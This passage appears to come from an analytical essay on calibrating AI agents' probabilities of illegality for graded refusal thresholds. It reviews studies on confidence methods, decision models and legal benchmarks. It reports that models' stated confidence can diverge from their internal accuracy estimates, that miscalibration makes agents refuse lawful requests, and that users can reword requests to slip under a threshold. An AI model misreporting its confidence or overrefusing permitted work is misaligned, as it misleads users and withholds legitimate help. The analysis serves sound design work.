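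Even 300 runs measure only how consistent the model is. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 99 trivia questions and sampled three more answers to each. All three extra answers matched the original wrong answer for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Agreement had a discrimination of 0.77 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Sonnet, while the models' stated confidence scored 0.96 and 0.94. These figures are rough because there were so few errors, but the gap is large. Newer models' answers may also vary too little for counting them to be informative. *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration*, whose tests include GPT-5.2, found that models tend to commit almost entirely to one option.

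The fourth method uses the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes a prompt. Researchers can fit a *probe*, a simple formula that uses these numbers to predict whether the model's answer is right. For the address request, the model answers "No" and the probe gives that answer a 91% chance of being right, so the probability of illegality is 9%. A probe adds almost no computation to each question. However, it requires legal questions with known answers to fit it on, and access to the model's activations, which outsiders have only for open models.

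Probes may find information that is missing from the probability a model states. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, fitted one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it would state. In one model, the first probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the share of repeated attempts that were correct, even though the prompt hadn't mentioned confidence. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the two directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer.

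This suggests that a model can have a fairly good estimate of its own accuracy and still state a different number. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, most pairs of directions are close to a right angle, so the low cosine doesn't rule out some correlation between the two quantities. Miao and Ungar also tested only open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. Some evidence suggests that a larger model acts on its uncertainty. When GPT-4o could decline to answer, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that a 0.1 rise in its calibrated confidence made it about 12 percentage points less likely to decline, while the question's difficulty had little additional effect.

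The last method uses a *decision model*, a language model built to return a probability for each listed option instead of text. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that the company TypeSafe released the first decision model, Jev, in September 2026, and that a community index listed more than 170 by October. The developer supplies the facts and a question. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan et al., 2026) describes three types of question: a choice among up to 255 options, a rating on an ordered scale, and a yes-or-no question.

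Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026), in *GLiDE*, explain how their decision model turns these inputs into probabilities:

- It joins the facts, the question and the options into one text, with a short code in front of each option.
- It processes the text once, and its last layer gives a score *z* to each of 255 possible codes.
- It drops the codes that the question didn't use and converts the remaining scores with the formula *p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ), where the sum runs over the listed options.

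If "illegal" scores 0.5 and "legal" scores 3.1, the probability of illegality is e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^3.1) = 1.65 / (1.65 + 22.2) = 6.9%. GLiDE's developers trained it partly on correct answers and partly on probabilities from other models, including one that reasoned at length before answering. They wanted some of the benefit of reasoning without the delay, and GLiDE takes about a tenth of a second per decision.

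Decision models are also cheap. Demir paid 1 to 6 cents per thousand multiple-choice legal questions for four of them, and 7 to 66 cents for six ordinary language models on low reasoning settings. Their main drawback for legal use is that they give no reasons, so a lawyer reviewing a refusal has only a number. Their probabilities also always add up to 100% over the listed options, so if the developer leaves out an option such as "depends on facts not given", the model has to divide that option's probability between "legal" and "illegal".

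| Method | What it returns | Probability of illegality | Access needed | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | "5" | 5% | Text | One answer |
| Token probability | "Yes" 3%, "No" 94% | 3.1% | Token probabilities | One word |
| P(True) | "No" is true: 88% | 12% | Token probabilities | Two short prompts |
| 20 samples | "No" 20 times | 0% | Text | Twenty answers |
| Probe | "No" is right: 91% | 9% | Model internals, solved questions | Very little once fitted |
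| Decision model | Illegal 6.9%, legal 93.1% | 6.9% | A decision model | One pass, no text |

With these numbers, the agent would copy the addresses if it used sampling and refuse if it used any other method. With a 10% threshold, it would refuse only if it used P(True). A developer therefore has to choose the method before setting the threshold, and test the two together.

### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

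Researchers have mostly tested the numbers that models state, usually as confidence in an answer. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average the models were 88% confident and 79% correct. But they were underconfident on easy science questions and reading comprehension, and overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they got only 59% right. Psychologists found this pattern, the *hard-easy effect*, in people decades ago.

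To vary the difficulty without changing the type of question, Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval. Each question gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states how likely the guess is to be correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. On the easier versions, the models tended to be underconfident.

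Confidence that responds only weakly to difficulty is enough to produce this pattern, because it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. An agent with the same weakness would give plainly lawful requests too high a probability of illegality and refuse some of them. It would also be too willing to act when it wrongly answered "legal" to a hard legal question.

The effect was much weaker in the newer of the eleven models. On LifeEval, Michael and colleagues found that overconfidence rose with difficulty at a slope of 0.73 for ordinary chat models but 0.17 for those marketed as reasoning models. The 34% and 9.6% figures are averages over both groups, so the gap between them probably overstates the problem in current models.

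ConfidenceBench, by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, tests slightly newer models. It has 200 private multiple-choice questions about imagined physical scenes, precise arithmetic, exact words in well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the color of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each of 15 models answered every question three times and stated its confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103, which is about the same as the 0.105 scored by a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question.

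Picking one of four options at random and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the fifteen models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst, at 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models in the test. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, was underconfident on all four types of question. The ranking is out of date because newer models have replaced most of the fifteen. But the range of scores is a good reason to test the particular model an agent will use, since its maker and release date are poor guides to its calibration.

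### Forecasting future events

Questions about the future are closer to legal prediction, because the model can't have memorized the answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on KalshiBench, 300 prediction-market questions that closed after the models' training data ended. Expected calibration error ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. Only Claude had a better Brier score than a forecaster who always gave the base rate of 40%. Nel concluded that every model was overconfident and that extended reasoning made calibration worse.

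The figure for GPT-5.2 is probably far too high. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for confidence "that the answer is 'yes'". Judging by its accuracy scores, GPT-5.2 must have answered "no" about 230 times, but it gave a number below 50 only once. It seems to have reported confidence in its own answer, so a confident and correct "no" would have counted as a confident and wrong "yes". This would also explain why, for its answers above 90% confidence, the paper reports 28% wrong in one place and only 34% right in another. On that reading, GPT-5.2 was 80% confident on average and 65% correct, so it was still overconfident, but by 15 points rather than 40. A refusal system would make the same mistake if it compared 90% confidence in the answer "legal" with a threshold for the probability of illegality.

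Claude Opus 4.5 used the whole scale, so its result is more reliable. It gave 36 events a probability below 10%, averaging 5.4%, but seven of them (19%) happened. An agent that underestimated the probability of illegality in the same way would often act when a 10% threshold required it to refuse.

Nel tested these five models in 2025. Newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol have since come out, so the KalshiBench figures are a poor guide to how well current models forecast.

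### Too low instead of too extreme, and the problem of coarse numbers

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, showed Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol results from biology experiments and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true. The models ranked true hypotheses above false ones moderately well, with a discrimination of about 0.75 for Claude and 0.74 for GPT, but their Brier scores were no better than always answering 50% would have scored.

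Igoe and colleagues call the models underconfident, meaning that the stated probabilities of truth were too low. In our terms this is a directional bias. The test itself may be part of the cause, because exactly half of its hypotheses were true. Telling the models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration but worsened their discrimination. If a model tends to give too low a probability to any claim, the effect on an agent's refusals will depend on how the legal question is worded. The agent would be too permissive if the model were asked whether an act is illegal, and too cautious if it were asked whether the act is lawful.

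Each model that wrote its probability as text also used fewer than 100 different values in about 13,000 forecasts. Michael and colleagues found similar clustering on LifeEval, where 91% of the chat models' confidence figures were round numbers, compared with 61% for reasoning models. Training for calibration may not fix this. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that fewer than 5% of the confidence figures from three small open models were below one half. When they trained one of the models with a reward for good calibration, its numbers still clustered. The training rewards only numbers that the model produces, so a number it almost never writes has little chance of becoming more common.

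Coarse probabilities are mostly harmless with a 50% threshold, because the agent would act whether a 20% is really 17% or 23%. But they can make a 1% threshold nearly useless. If the model gives only multiples of 5%, the agent can act only when the estimate is 0%.

This can happen even when the probabilities are perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model assigns a 2% probability of illegality to each of a thousand requests. For 800 of them the true probability is 0.5%, and for the other 200 it is 8%, so 20 of the thousand are illegal, which matches the 2%. With *H* = 99*B* and a 1% threshold, the agent refuses all thousand, including 980 lawful ones, for a loss of 980*B*. An agent that could distinguish the two groups would go ahead with the 800, four of which would be illegal, and refuse the 200, 184 of which would be lawful. Its loss would be 4 × 99*B* + 184*B* = 580*B*, although the expected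 calibration error is zero in both cases.

A developer could ask for odds such as "1 in 400", which allows finer answers but doesn't make them accurate. Token probabilities and decision models have the advantage of returning a continuous number. When Igoe and colleagues replaced a model's text output with a single numerical output and trained it on known results, the resolution became 18 to 50 times finer, and discrimination rose to 0.82.

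### How decision models have performed

Decision models, which TypeSafe and other developers advertise as calibrated, are often better calibrated than ordinary models. *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin et al., 2026) tested 25 model configurations on about 11,000 questions. With reasoning switched off, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol were slightly more accurate than Jev, but their expected calibration errors were 0.116 and 0.131, compared with Jev's 0.053. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with hidden questions, GLiDE's error was 0.020 overall, ranging from 0.018 on language tasks to 0.075 on questions that required knowledge. Duan and colleagues similarly found that decision models do best when the evidence is in the prompt, and fall behind ordinary models in fields that need specialist knowledge, such as law.

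The leaderboard also gives a rough idea of how GLiDE does near a 1% threshold. Of all its answers, 0.72% were wrong despite a confidence of at least 95%, compared with 2.65% for Jev. At most 56% of GLiDE's answers had that much confidence, so at least 1.3% of those answers were wrong. That is good for a general-purpose model, but it doesn't show whether an answer with 99.5% confidence is wrong one time in 200.

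Sharma and colleagues judged Jev less favorably after testing it on new questions, such as how urgent a customer's complaint is. They generated the questions from written rules so that no model could have seen the answers. Jev was underconfident on nearly all of them, although it was overconfident on the Hugging Face leaderboard. The hard-easy effect might explain part of the difference, because many of the new questions had obvious answers, but Jev was also underconfident on the harder ones. Sharma and colleagues also found that acting on Jev's probabilities can be worse than taking its top answer when one kind of error is more harmful than the other, which is the situation graded thresholds are meant for.

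Another test removed a fact so that two answers became equally good. Jev still gave one of them a probability of 89% on average, while the smaller open models divided their probability more evenly. In the legal example, Jev might likewise give a confident answer when nobody has said whether the pages are behind a login, and the agent would then have no reason to check the website.

A model built to return probabilities can also be miscalibrated. Before its developers applied a fitted correction to its output, the system in *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) averaged 87% confidence on multiple-choice questions but answered only 68% correctly.

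### Sensitivity to wording

Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can change the number that any of these methods gives. Meyer and colleagues kept each trivia answer fixed and asked for the confidence again in two equivalent ways, one of which asked for the probability that the answer was wrong. The stated confidence moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold. Sharma and colleagues restated the same rule in different words, and Jev's accuracy on one task varied by 24 points.

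Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested five ways of estimating confidence on nine models. They found that even methods with good calibration or discrimination could give estimates that shifted with the wording of the prompt, or that stayed the same when the answer changed.

A shift of 4 points rarely matters at a 50% threshold, but it is four times the size of a 1% threshold. Shifts may be smaller when the model is nearly certain, but Meyer and colleagues didn't measure that case separately. Still, a user who wants an agent to do something legally doubtful could rephrase the request until the probability fell below the threshold. Developers can limit this by fixing the wording of the legal question, so that only the description of the facts varies. They can also ask the question in several ways, including whether the act is legal and whether it is illegal,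 and escalate the request if the answers disagree widely.

### Whether more reasoning helps

Reasoning before answering usually improves calibration, although the evidence is mixed. The cleanest comparisons vary how much the same model reasons. Duan and colleagues found that switching reasoning on reduced expected calibration error from 0.170 to 0.101 for Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, and from 0.192 to 0.145 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both models also became more accurate, by about six or seven points. This may explain some of the improvement, because a model that always sounds confident is less overconfident when it is right more often.

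On ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but did not improve further at high effort (0.121). On LifeEval, the average calibration error was 0.037 for reasoning models and 0.150 for chat models, though the models differed in more than their reasoning. The KalshiBench results show the opposite, but they also compare different models, and the result for GPT-5.2 probably comes from the misread scale.

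Miao and Ungar present more serious contrary evidence. When their small models rated their confidence without solving the problem, the internal directions for confidence and accuracy were weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When the models solved the problem and rated their confidence in the same response, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, so the two directions largely opposed each other, possibly because a finished chain of reasoning looks convincing whether or not it is correct. If larger models behave the same way, an agent would do better to analyze the law in one call and ask for the probability of illegality in another. This roughly doubles the number of calls, but it is easy to test on any model that accepts text.

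## How well calibrated models are on legal questions

Researchers have tested models' confidence on several kinds of legal question, such as which court decided a case, what an earlier case held and whether a contract allows copying. An agent asked to copy home addresses from a website must instead find the laws that apply and work out how they bear on facts no court has described. Good calibration on the existing tests is therefore only weak evidence that a model's probabilities of illegality are well calibrated. Poor calibration is more informative, because a model that is overconfident about what a case held will probably be overconfident in any judgment that relies on that case.

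### Early models and case law

In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 about randomly chosen US federal court cases. The questions ranged from simple ones, such as whether a case exists or who wrote the opinion, to harder ones, such as whether two decisions agree. GPT-4 did best, giving false answers 58% of the time, and Llama 2 did worst, at 88%. All four models are long out of date, so these scores don't tell us how current models perform, but the study still shows how calibration figures can mislead.

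The researchers measured a model's confidence by sampling ten more answers to each question and counting how many matched its main answer. Expected calibration error was 0.057 for PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2. GPT-4 was the most accurate model but only the third best calibrated. All four models erred towards overconfidence.

Dahl and colleagues found that calibration was worse on complex questions. When they asked GPT-4 whether two Supreme Court decisions agreed, it was right 54% of the time, barely better than chance, and its calibration error was 0.369. All of that error was overconfidence, so its average confidence must have been about 91%.

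They also report worse calibration for lower courts, though their detailed figures don't show this for every task. When GPT-4 had to name the court that decided a case, its calibration error was zero for Supreme Court cases and 0.36 for appeals court cases. When it had to name the author of the opinion, the error was higher for the Supreme Court (0.44) than for district courts (0.30).

A model can appear well calibrated if every question in a test has the same answer. GPT-3.5 had a calibration error of only 0.004 when asked whether district court cases existed, because every case in the test was real and it nearly always said yes. It also said that 97% of invented cases existed. A test made up entirely of illegal acts would likewise give an excellent score to a model that called everything illegal.

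Llama 2 got a good score in a different way. Its calibration error fell from 0.421 to 0.035 after the researchers fitted a correction to its confidence, but only because the correction compressed all its confidence figures into the range below 30%. The corrected model is close to the constant model from the first section, a case that Wang and colleagues also warn about.

### When none of the listed answers is right

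Demir tested current models on the harder problem of noticing that the right legal authority is missing. The questions came from CaseHOLD, a dataset of excerpts from US court opinions. Each excerpt cites an earlier case, and the model has to choose which of five holdings (statements of what a court decided) the excerpt attributes to that case. In a second version, Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions.

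An agent could easily face the same problem. If it looks for a precedent that permits copying addresses and settles on one that doesn't apply, it will underestimate the probability that copying them is illegal.

In the table below, a wrong pick means choosing a holding when none was right, and a false abstention means choosing "none" when the right holding was among the options.

| Model | Type | Accuracy, original test | Wrong picks | False abstentions |
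|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision model | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Language model | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision model | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | Decision model | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision model | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Language model | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small | Language model | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% |
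| GPT-6 Luna | Language model | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Language model | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Language model | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Accuracy on the original test was a poor guide to how often a model would pick a wrong holding when the right one could be missing. Gemini 3.8 Flash and pplx-decider were almost equally accurate on the original questions, but pplx-decider made many more of these wrong picks. Jev made the fewest, but it also rejected about a quarter of the questions that had a right answer.

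A user can change this balance for a decision model by setting a cutoff on the probability it gives to "none". That probability separated the two kinds of question fairly well, with a discrimination of 0.73 for GPT-6 Luna Decisions and 0.89 for pplx-decider. Still, no decision model detected more missing holdings than Gemini at the same rate of false abstentions. With its cutoff set to match that rate, pplx-decider would have detected 58% of them, compared with Gemini's 62%.

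The language models in the main test gave answers but no confidence ratings. In a pilot with 1,000 of the questions, Demir also asked GPT-6 Luna to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Luna picked a holding in 60% of the questions that had no correct holding, and its confidence in those wrong picks averaged 91%. Its expected calibration error was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models on the same questions.

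Luna's confidence was still useful for filtering its answers. Rejecting every answer with less than 90% confidence cut its wrong picks to about the level that Demir achieved by letting a decision model veto Luna's answers. But a developer who read the 91% as the probability of a correct answer would expect about one such answer in eleven to be wrong, when all of them were. The 90% figure was therefore useful as a cutoff but not as a probability, and finding a good cutoff requires questions with known answers.

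The results probably understate how well calibrated language models can be. Most of the six models were small and cheap, and all but GPT-4o-mini (which has no reasoning setting) ran at their lowest reasoning setting above none. More reasoning usually improves calibration, as the previous section described. A developer's largest model, given time to reason, might do much better than Luna, but we can't tell from Demir's study by how much.

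Memorization is a smaller worry. The cases all date from before 2021, so they may be in the models' training data, and Gemini could pick the right holding 74% of the time from the citation alone. However, replacing the names and citations with fictitious ones lowered the models' accuracy by at most 5.7 percentage points, so they don't seem to rely on recognizing the case.

### Good calibration with different amounts of knowledge

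Demir also trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate Jev, using Jev's probabilities for 10,000 questions but not the correct answers. Training reduced Qwen3-8B's expected calibration error from 0.504 to 0.025, which is lower than Jev's 0.056. The training took about 90 minutes on one graphics card, so a law firm could do this without sending client documents to an outside company.

A second copy, trained on the correct answers instead, had almost the same calibration error:

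| Version of Qwen3-8B | ECE | Accuracy | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.504 | 43.6% | 0.658 |
| Trained on Jev's probabilities | 0.025 | 63.8% | 0.777 |
| Trained on correct answers | 0.023 | 74.9% | 0.889 |

Here discrimination measures how well the probability of "none" separates questions with no correct holding from questions that have one. The two trained copies look interchangeable by ECE, although one discriminates considerably better than the other. If that advantage carried over to judging whether acts are legal, the copy that discriminates better would refuse fewer lawful acts under a graded threshold while letting through the same number of illegal ones.

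It is also uncertain whether the calibration would carry over. The training and test questions came from the same dataset, and Demir trained each version only once. A model could be well calibrated on CaseHOLD because it has learned how often CaseHOLD questions are hard, but lose that calibration when a user asks about data protection.

Demir then tested ways of combining a decision model with a language model, some of which used cutoffs on the decision model's probabilities. Demir scored each by adding *k* times the number of wrong holdings accepted to the number of needless reviews, meaning questions sent to a human although the right holding was available. One wrong holding therefore counts as much as *k* needless reviews, and *k* corresponds to the ratio of harm to benefit in the refusal formula. A *k* of 1 gives a 50% threshold, 5 gives about 17% and 10 gives about 9%.

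On its own, Gemini accepted a wrong holding in 18.4% of questions and caused a needless review in 3.0%. If the system accepted Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider agreed, wrong holdings fell to 9.4% but needless reviews rose to 12.7%. Per hundred questions, the losses are:

| Value of *k* | Gemini alone | Gemini, if pplx-decider agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.4 | 22.1 |
| 5 | 95.0 | 59.7 |
| 10 | 187.0 | 106.7 |

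The second opinion is clearly worth having at *k* = 5 but not at *k* = 1. At *k* = 10, the best policy for most pairs of models was stricter than just requiring the two models to agree. It sent more than half of the questions to a human and accepted a wrong holding on at most about 2% of questions.

This result is encouraging for graded rules in general, because it shows that caution can be adjusted to how bad an error would be, but it is weaker evidence for using the probabilities directly. Demir chose the cutoffs by testing them on the 30% of questions whose answers were known, so the probabilities only had to rank the questions well. The values of *k* were also illustrative, since nobody has measured how much worse a wrong citation is than a wasted review, and they were all far below the 99 that corresponds to a 1% threshold.

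### Models that repeat the same wrong answer

*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes the strongest language models in these legal tests. It compares Jev with nine language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5, on the ContractNLI dataset. The task is to decide whether a confidentiality agreement supports, contradicts or doesn't address a statement, such as that the recipient may copy the confidential information.

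The study didn't ask for probabilities. It measured accuracy and whether a model gave the same answer when the researchers repeated the question or changed how they presented it, for example by showing other statements alongside. Four models answered one question about each of 93 contracts twelve times:

| Model | Same answer all twelve times | Wrong all twelve times | Error rate when unanimous |
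|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 84 | 17 | 20% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77 | 11 | 14% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72 | 8 | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76 | 6 | 8% |

In a smaller test with 30 contracts, GPT-6 Astra answered 28 questions the same way every time, and six of those answers were wrong. The test had too few questions to rank GPT-6 Astra against the other models, but it does show that a powerful model can be consistently wrong about a contract.

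An agent that treated agreement among its answers as confidence would be 100% confident in all of these errors. Even Claude's 8% error rate is too high for such an agent to use a 1% threshold. Taking a majority vote among three answers changed accuracy by about one percentage point at most, and Zhang and colleagues couldn't distinguish any of the changes from chance. Some of the apparent errors may be disputable, because the study took the dataset's existing labels as correct. But disputed labels can't explain why Jev had nearly three times as many persistent errors as Claude on the same questions.

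The models also made different kinds of errors. Claude correctly classified 85% of statements that the contract didn't mention, but only 66% of those it contradicted. Jev correctly classified 60% and 92%, respectively. The contradiction figures come from 13 contracts, so they are rough. If the pattern is real, an agent using Claude might be more likely to miss that a website's terms forbid copying, while one using Jev might find rules in the terms that aren't there.

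Jev's result is odd because it was the model most likely to answer "none" in Demir's test. Thirteen of its seventeen persistent errors here were about matters the contract didn't mention. The two studies used slightly different versions of Jev, but the more likely explanation is that caution on one legal task doesn't guarantee caution on another. A developer would need to test a model on judgments close to the ones its agent will make.

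### Whether models can tell which legal questions they will get wrong

A badly scaled confidence score is still useful if it is lower on the questions a model gets wrong, because a developer can correct the scale. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) tested whether this was true of twenty models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its 1,000 legal questions came from LegalBench, a large collection of legal tasks, and each asked whether a contract excerpt contained a particular type of clause. Before answering, the model predicted, yes or no, whether it could answer correctly without a formal definition of the clause.

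For each question, Moran and Whiting calculated one score from the pattern of the models' yes and no replies and another from the pattern of right and wrong answers. If the replies reflected how hard each question was, the two scores should rise and fall together. Their correlation was 0.04, practically zero, and it was no stronger when the researchers excluded questions on which nearly all the models agreed.

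They then asked Gemini 2.0 Flash the yes-or-no question twenty times for each contract question and used the share of yes replies as a finer measure of confidence. This measure's discrimination was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Pooling all the models' replies raised it only to 0.53, so asking several models how sure they are would have helped very little.

The text that Gemini wrote before saying yes or no was more informative. Moran and Whiting fitted a simple formula to features of the question and of this text, such as the text's length and the number of words like "maybe". The formula predicted which answers were right with a discrimination of 0.79, compared with 0.66 for a formula that used only the question. So part of the improvement came from learning which questions were hard, and the rest from signs of doubt in the text. The formulas had the advantage of training on questions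 with known answers, but a developer could do the same for an agent.

These results measure discrimination but not calibration, because a single yes or no can't be compared with a frequency the way "5%" can. The prompt may also have affected them. A model might say yes because it thinks a definition is unnecessary, without considering whether it will read the contract correctly. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also well behind the best models now available. The study gives a reason to check whether a model's confidence separates right from wrong legal answers before rescaling it, but it doesn't settle whether confidence does so in newer models or when expressed as a probability.

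### Recently changed law

Even a model that is usually well calibrated may be confidently wrong when the law has changed since its training. Suppose a country banned searchable lists of home addresses last spring. A model trained on twenty years of earlier text might put the probability of illegality at 2%, because all of that text described such lists as legal. If the country had instead repealed a ban, the model's probability would be too high.

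In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) looked for this problem in Indian contract law. They gave 60 short cases to ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), the search engine Perplexity and the Meta AI assistant in WhatsApp. Ten of the cases concerned specific performance, in which a court orders someone to carry out a contract instead of just paying damages. A 2018 act had made this remedy much less dependent on the judge's discretion. For every case, each system gave a verdict, the statute it relied on and its confidence from 1 to 10.

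| System | Correct, other 50 cases | Correct, 10 cases on specific performance | Average confidence | Wrong with confidence of 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 46 | 7 | 9.4 | 4 of 60 (6.7%) |
| Perplexity | 40 | 6 | 8.8 | 9 of 60 (15.0%) |
| Meta AI | 36 | 5 | 9.1 | 19 of 60 (31.7%) |

The high-confidence error rate in the last column divides confident errors by all 60 cases instead of only those in which the system was confident, so it doesn't measure calibration, as John and colleagues acknowledge. But we can use it to estimate how often confident answers were wrong. If ChatGPT gave whole-number scores, its average of 9.4 means that at least 41 of them were 9 or 10. Between 7% and 10% of its confident answers were therefore wrong, which is not far from what a score of 9 out of 10 would suggest. Meta AI, by contrast, got 19 cases wrong and gave all of them a 9 or 10, so at least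 32% of its confident answers were wrong.

John and colleagues say that some of the confidence may be a response to the prompt, which told each system to act as a senior jurist equivalent to a justice of India's Supreme Court and to give a definitive verdict. A developer asking for a probability of illegality should avoid such a prompt and let the model answer that the law is unsettled.

One case turned on whether the 2018 act applied to contracts made before it. The Supreme Court had said in 2022 that it did not, but recalled that judgment in 2024, which left the question open. Meta AI treated the matter as settled and rated its answer 10 out of 10. In another case, Perplexity invented a seven-day period for fixing a breach, although the amended law requires at least 30 days' written notice. Perplexity searches the web for its answers, so access to current sources doesn't reliably prevent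 this kind of mistake.

The researchers suggest that the many older judgments may outweigh the newer statute in a model's training, but they can't test this from the outside. Their evidence that amended law is especially hard is also weak. Each system got only one fewer case right on specific performance than on damages and contract terms, with ten cases in each group. The earlier study by Dahl and colleagues gives some independent support, since the models it tested made the most errors on the oldest and newest Supreme Court cases.

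Users can add to the problem by misstating the law. Dahl and colleagues asked models what year the Supreme Court had overruled decisions that it had never overruled. GPT-4 accepted the false premise 53% of the time and PaLM 2 always did. Newer models may do this less often, but an agent's user has a motive to say that a court has struck down an inconvenient law. It would be safer for the agent to check such a claim before lowering its estimated probability of illegality.

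### Testing probabilities of illegality directly

None of these studies asked a model for the probability that a contemplated act is illegal and compared it with the right answer. Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) came closest in *The Craft of Selective Prediction*. They trained small text classifiers to predict human-rights violations from the facts of European court cases and found that larger models tended to be overconfident. But those cases had already reached a court, and the facts came from the judgments. The studies also don't show how well calibrated the strongest 2026 models are when they state legal probabilities, because the contract comparison that included GPT-6 Astra scored only its answers.

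A direct test would need a set of acts already labeled legal or illegal. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Müller and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this. It expands 60 ordinary requests to agents into 600 by generating variations. The requests are divided among data protection, copyright, consumer protection, competition, discrimination and scientific misconduct. An agent can carry out each request lawfully or unlawfully, and a rubric with citations to EU law specifies which uses of the agent's tools are illegal.

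Seven models from 2025 acted lawfully in 38% (Qwen3 14B) to 55% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of trials. Including the relevant legislation in Gemini's instructions made almost no difference. The figures measure only what the agents did. An agent that broke data protection law may have thought the act was lawful, or may never have considered the law. Asking for a probability of illegality would help distinguish these cases, which matters because a refusal threshold can only help if the agent has noticed that the act might be illegal.

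The benchmark could be adapted as follows:

1. For each request, write out a lawful and an unlawful way of carrying it out, as two separate acts.
2. Describe one act at a time to the model and ask for the probability that a well-informed court would hold it illegal. Use the same prompt and reasoning setting that the agent will use.
3. Compare the probabilities with the rubric. Report the Brier score and discrimination, and report calibration separately for acts the model considers probably legal and probably illegal.
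4. Count how many of the acts below each proposed threshold are in fact illegal.

The last step needs the most data. As with repeated sampling, testing a 1% threshold requires about 300 acts that the model rates below 1%, none of them illegal, while testing a 10% threshold requires about 30 rated below 10%. Variations on one request don't count as separate evidence, because a model that misunderstands the request will probably get all of them wrong. Sixty original requests might be enough to test a 10% threshold, but are far too few for 1%.

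Pairing the acts would also make half of them illegal, a much higher base rate than most agents will encounter. The test would also need many plainly lawful requests, to check whether the model can give them probabilities low enough to let the agent act. Other useful additions would be acts whose legality changed on a known date, and versions of the same request with an important fact removed, such as whether a page is behind a login.

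The rubric suits clear violations, but for acts on which lawyers disagree, the developer would need probabilities from a panel instead. Lichkovski and colleagues have kept part of their benchmark private. Those requests would be the best to use, since a model can't have learned the answers in training.

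## How calibration errors change decisions at different thresholds

A wrong probability does damage only if it changes what the agent does. Suppose the true chance that copying the home addresses is illegal is 5%, and the threshold is 1%. An estimate of 15% is ten points too high, but the agent still correctly refuses. An estimate of 0.8% is only about four points too low, but it leads the agent to copy the addresses. The accuracy needed therefore depends on the threshold, and a graded rule requires the most accuracy for the most serious acts.

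### The cost of a wrong decision

Let *p* be the true probability of illegality and *q* the probability that the model gives. Acting has an expected loss of *pH* and refusing has one of (1 − *p*)*B*. The difference between them is

*pH* − (1 − *p*)*B* = (*B* + *H*)(*p* − *t*),

where *t* = *B* / (*B* + *H*) is the threshold derived in the first section. The agent doesn't know *p*, so it compares *q* with *t*. If *p* and *q* are on the same side of *t*, the agent makes the right choice and the error costs nothing. If they are on opposite sides, it makes the worse choice, and the extra expected loss is

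(*B* + *H*)|*p* − *t*| = *B*|*p*/*t* − 1|.

The two forms are equal because *B* + *H* = *B*/*t*. Neither contains *q*, so once the model's probability is on the wrong side of the threshold, its distance from the threshold makes no difference.

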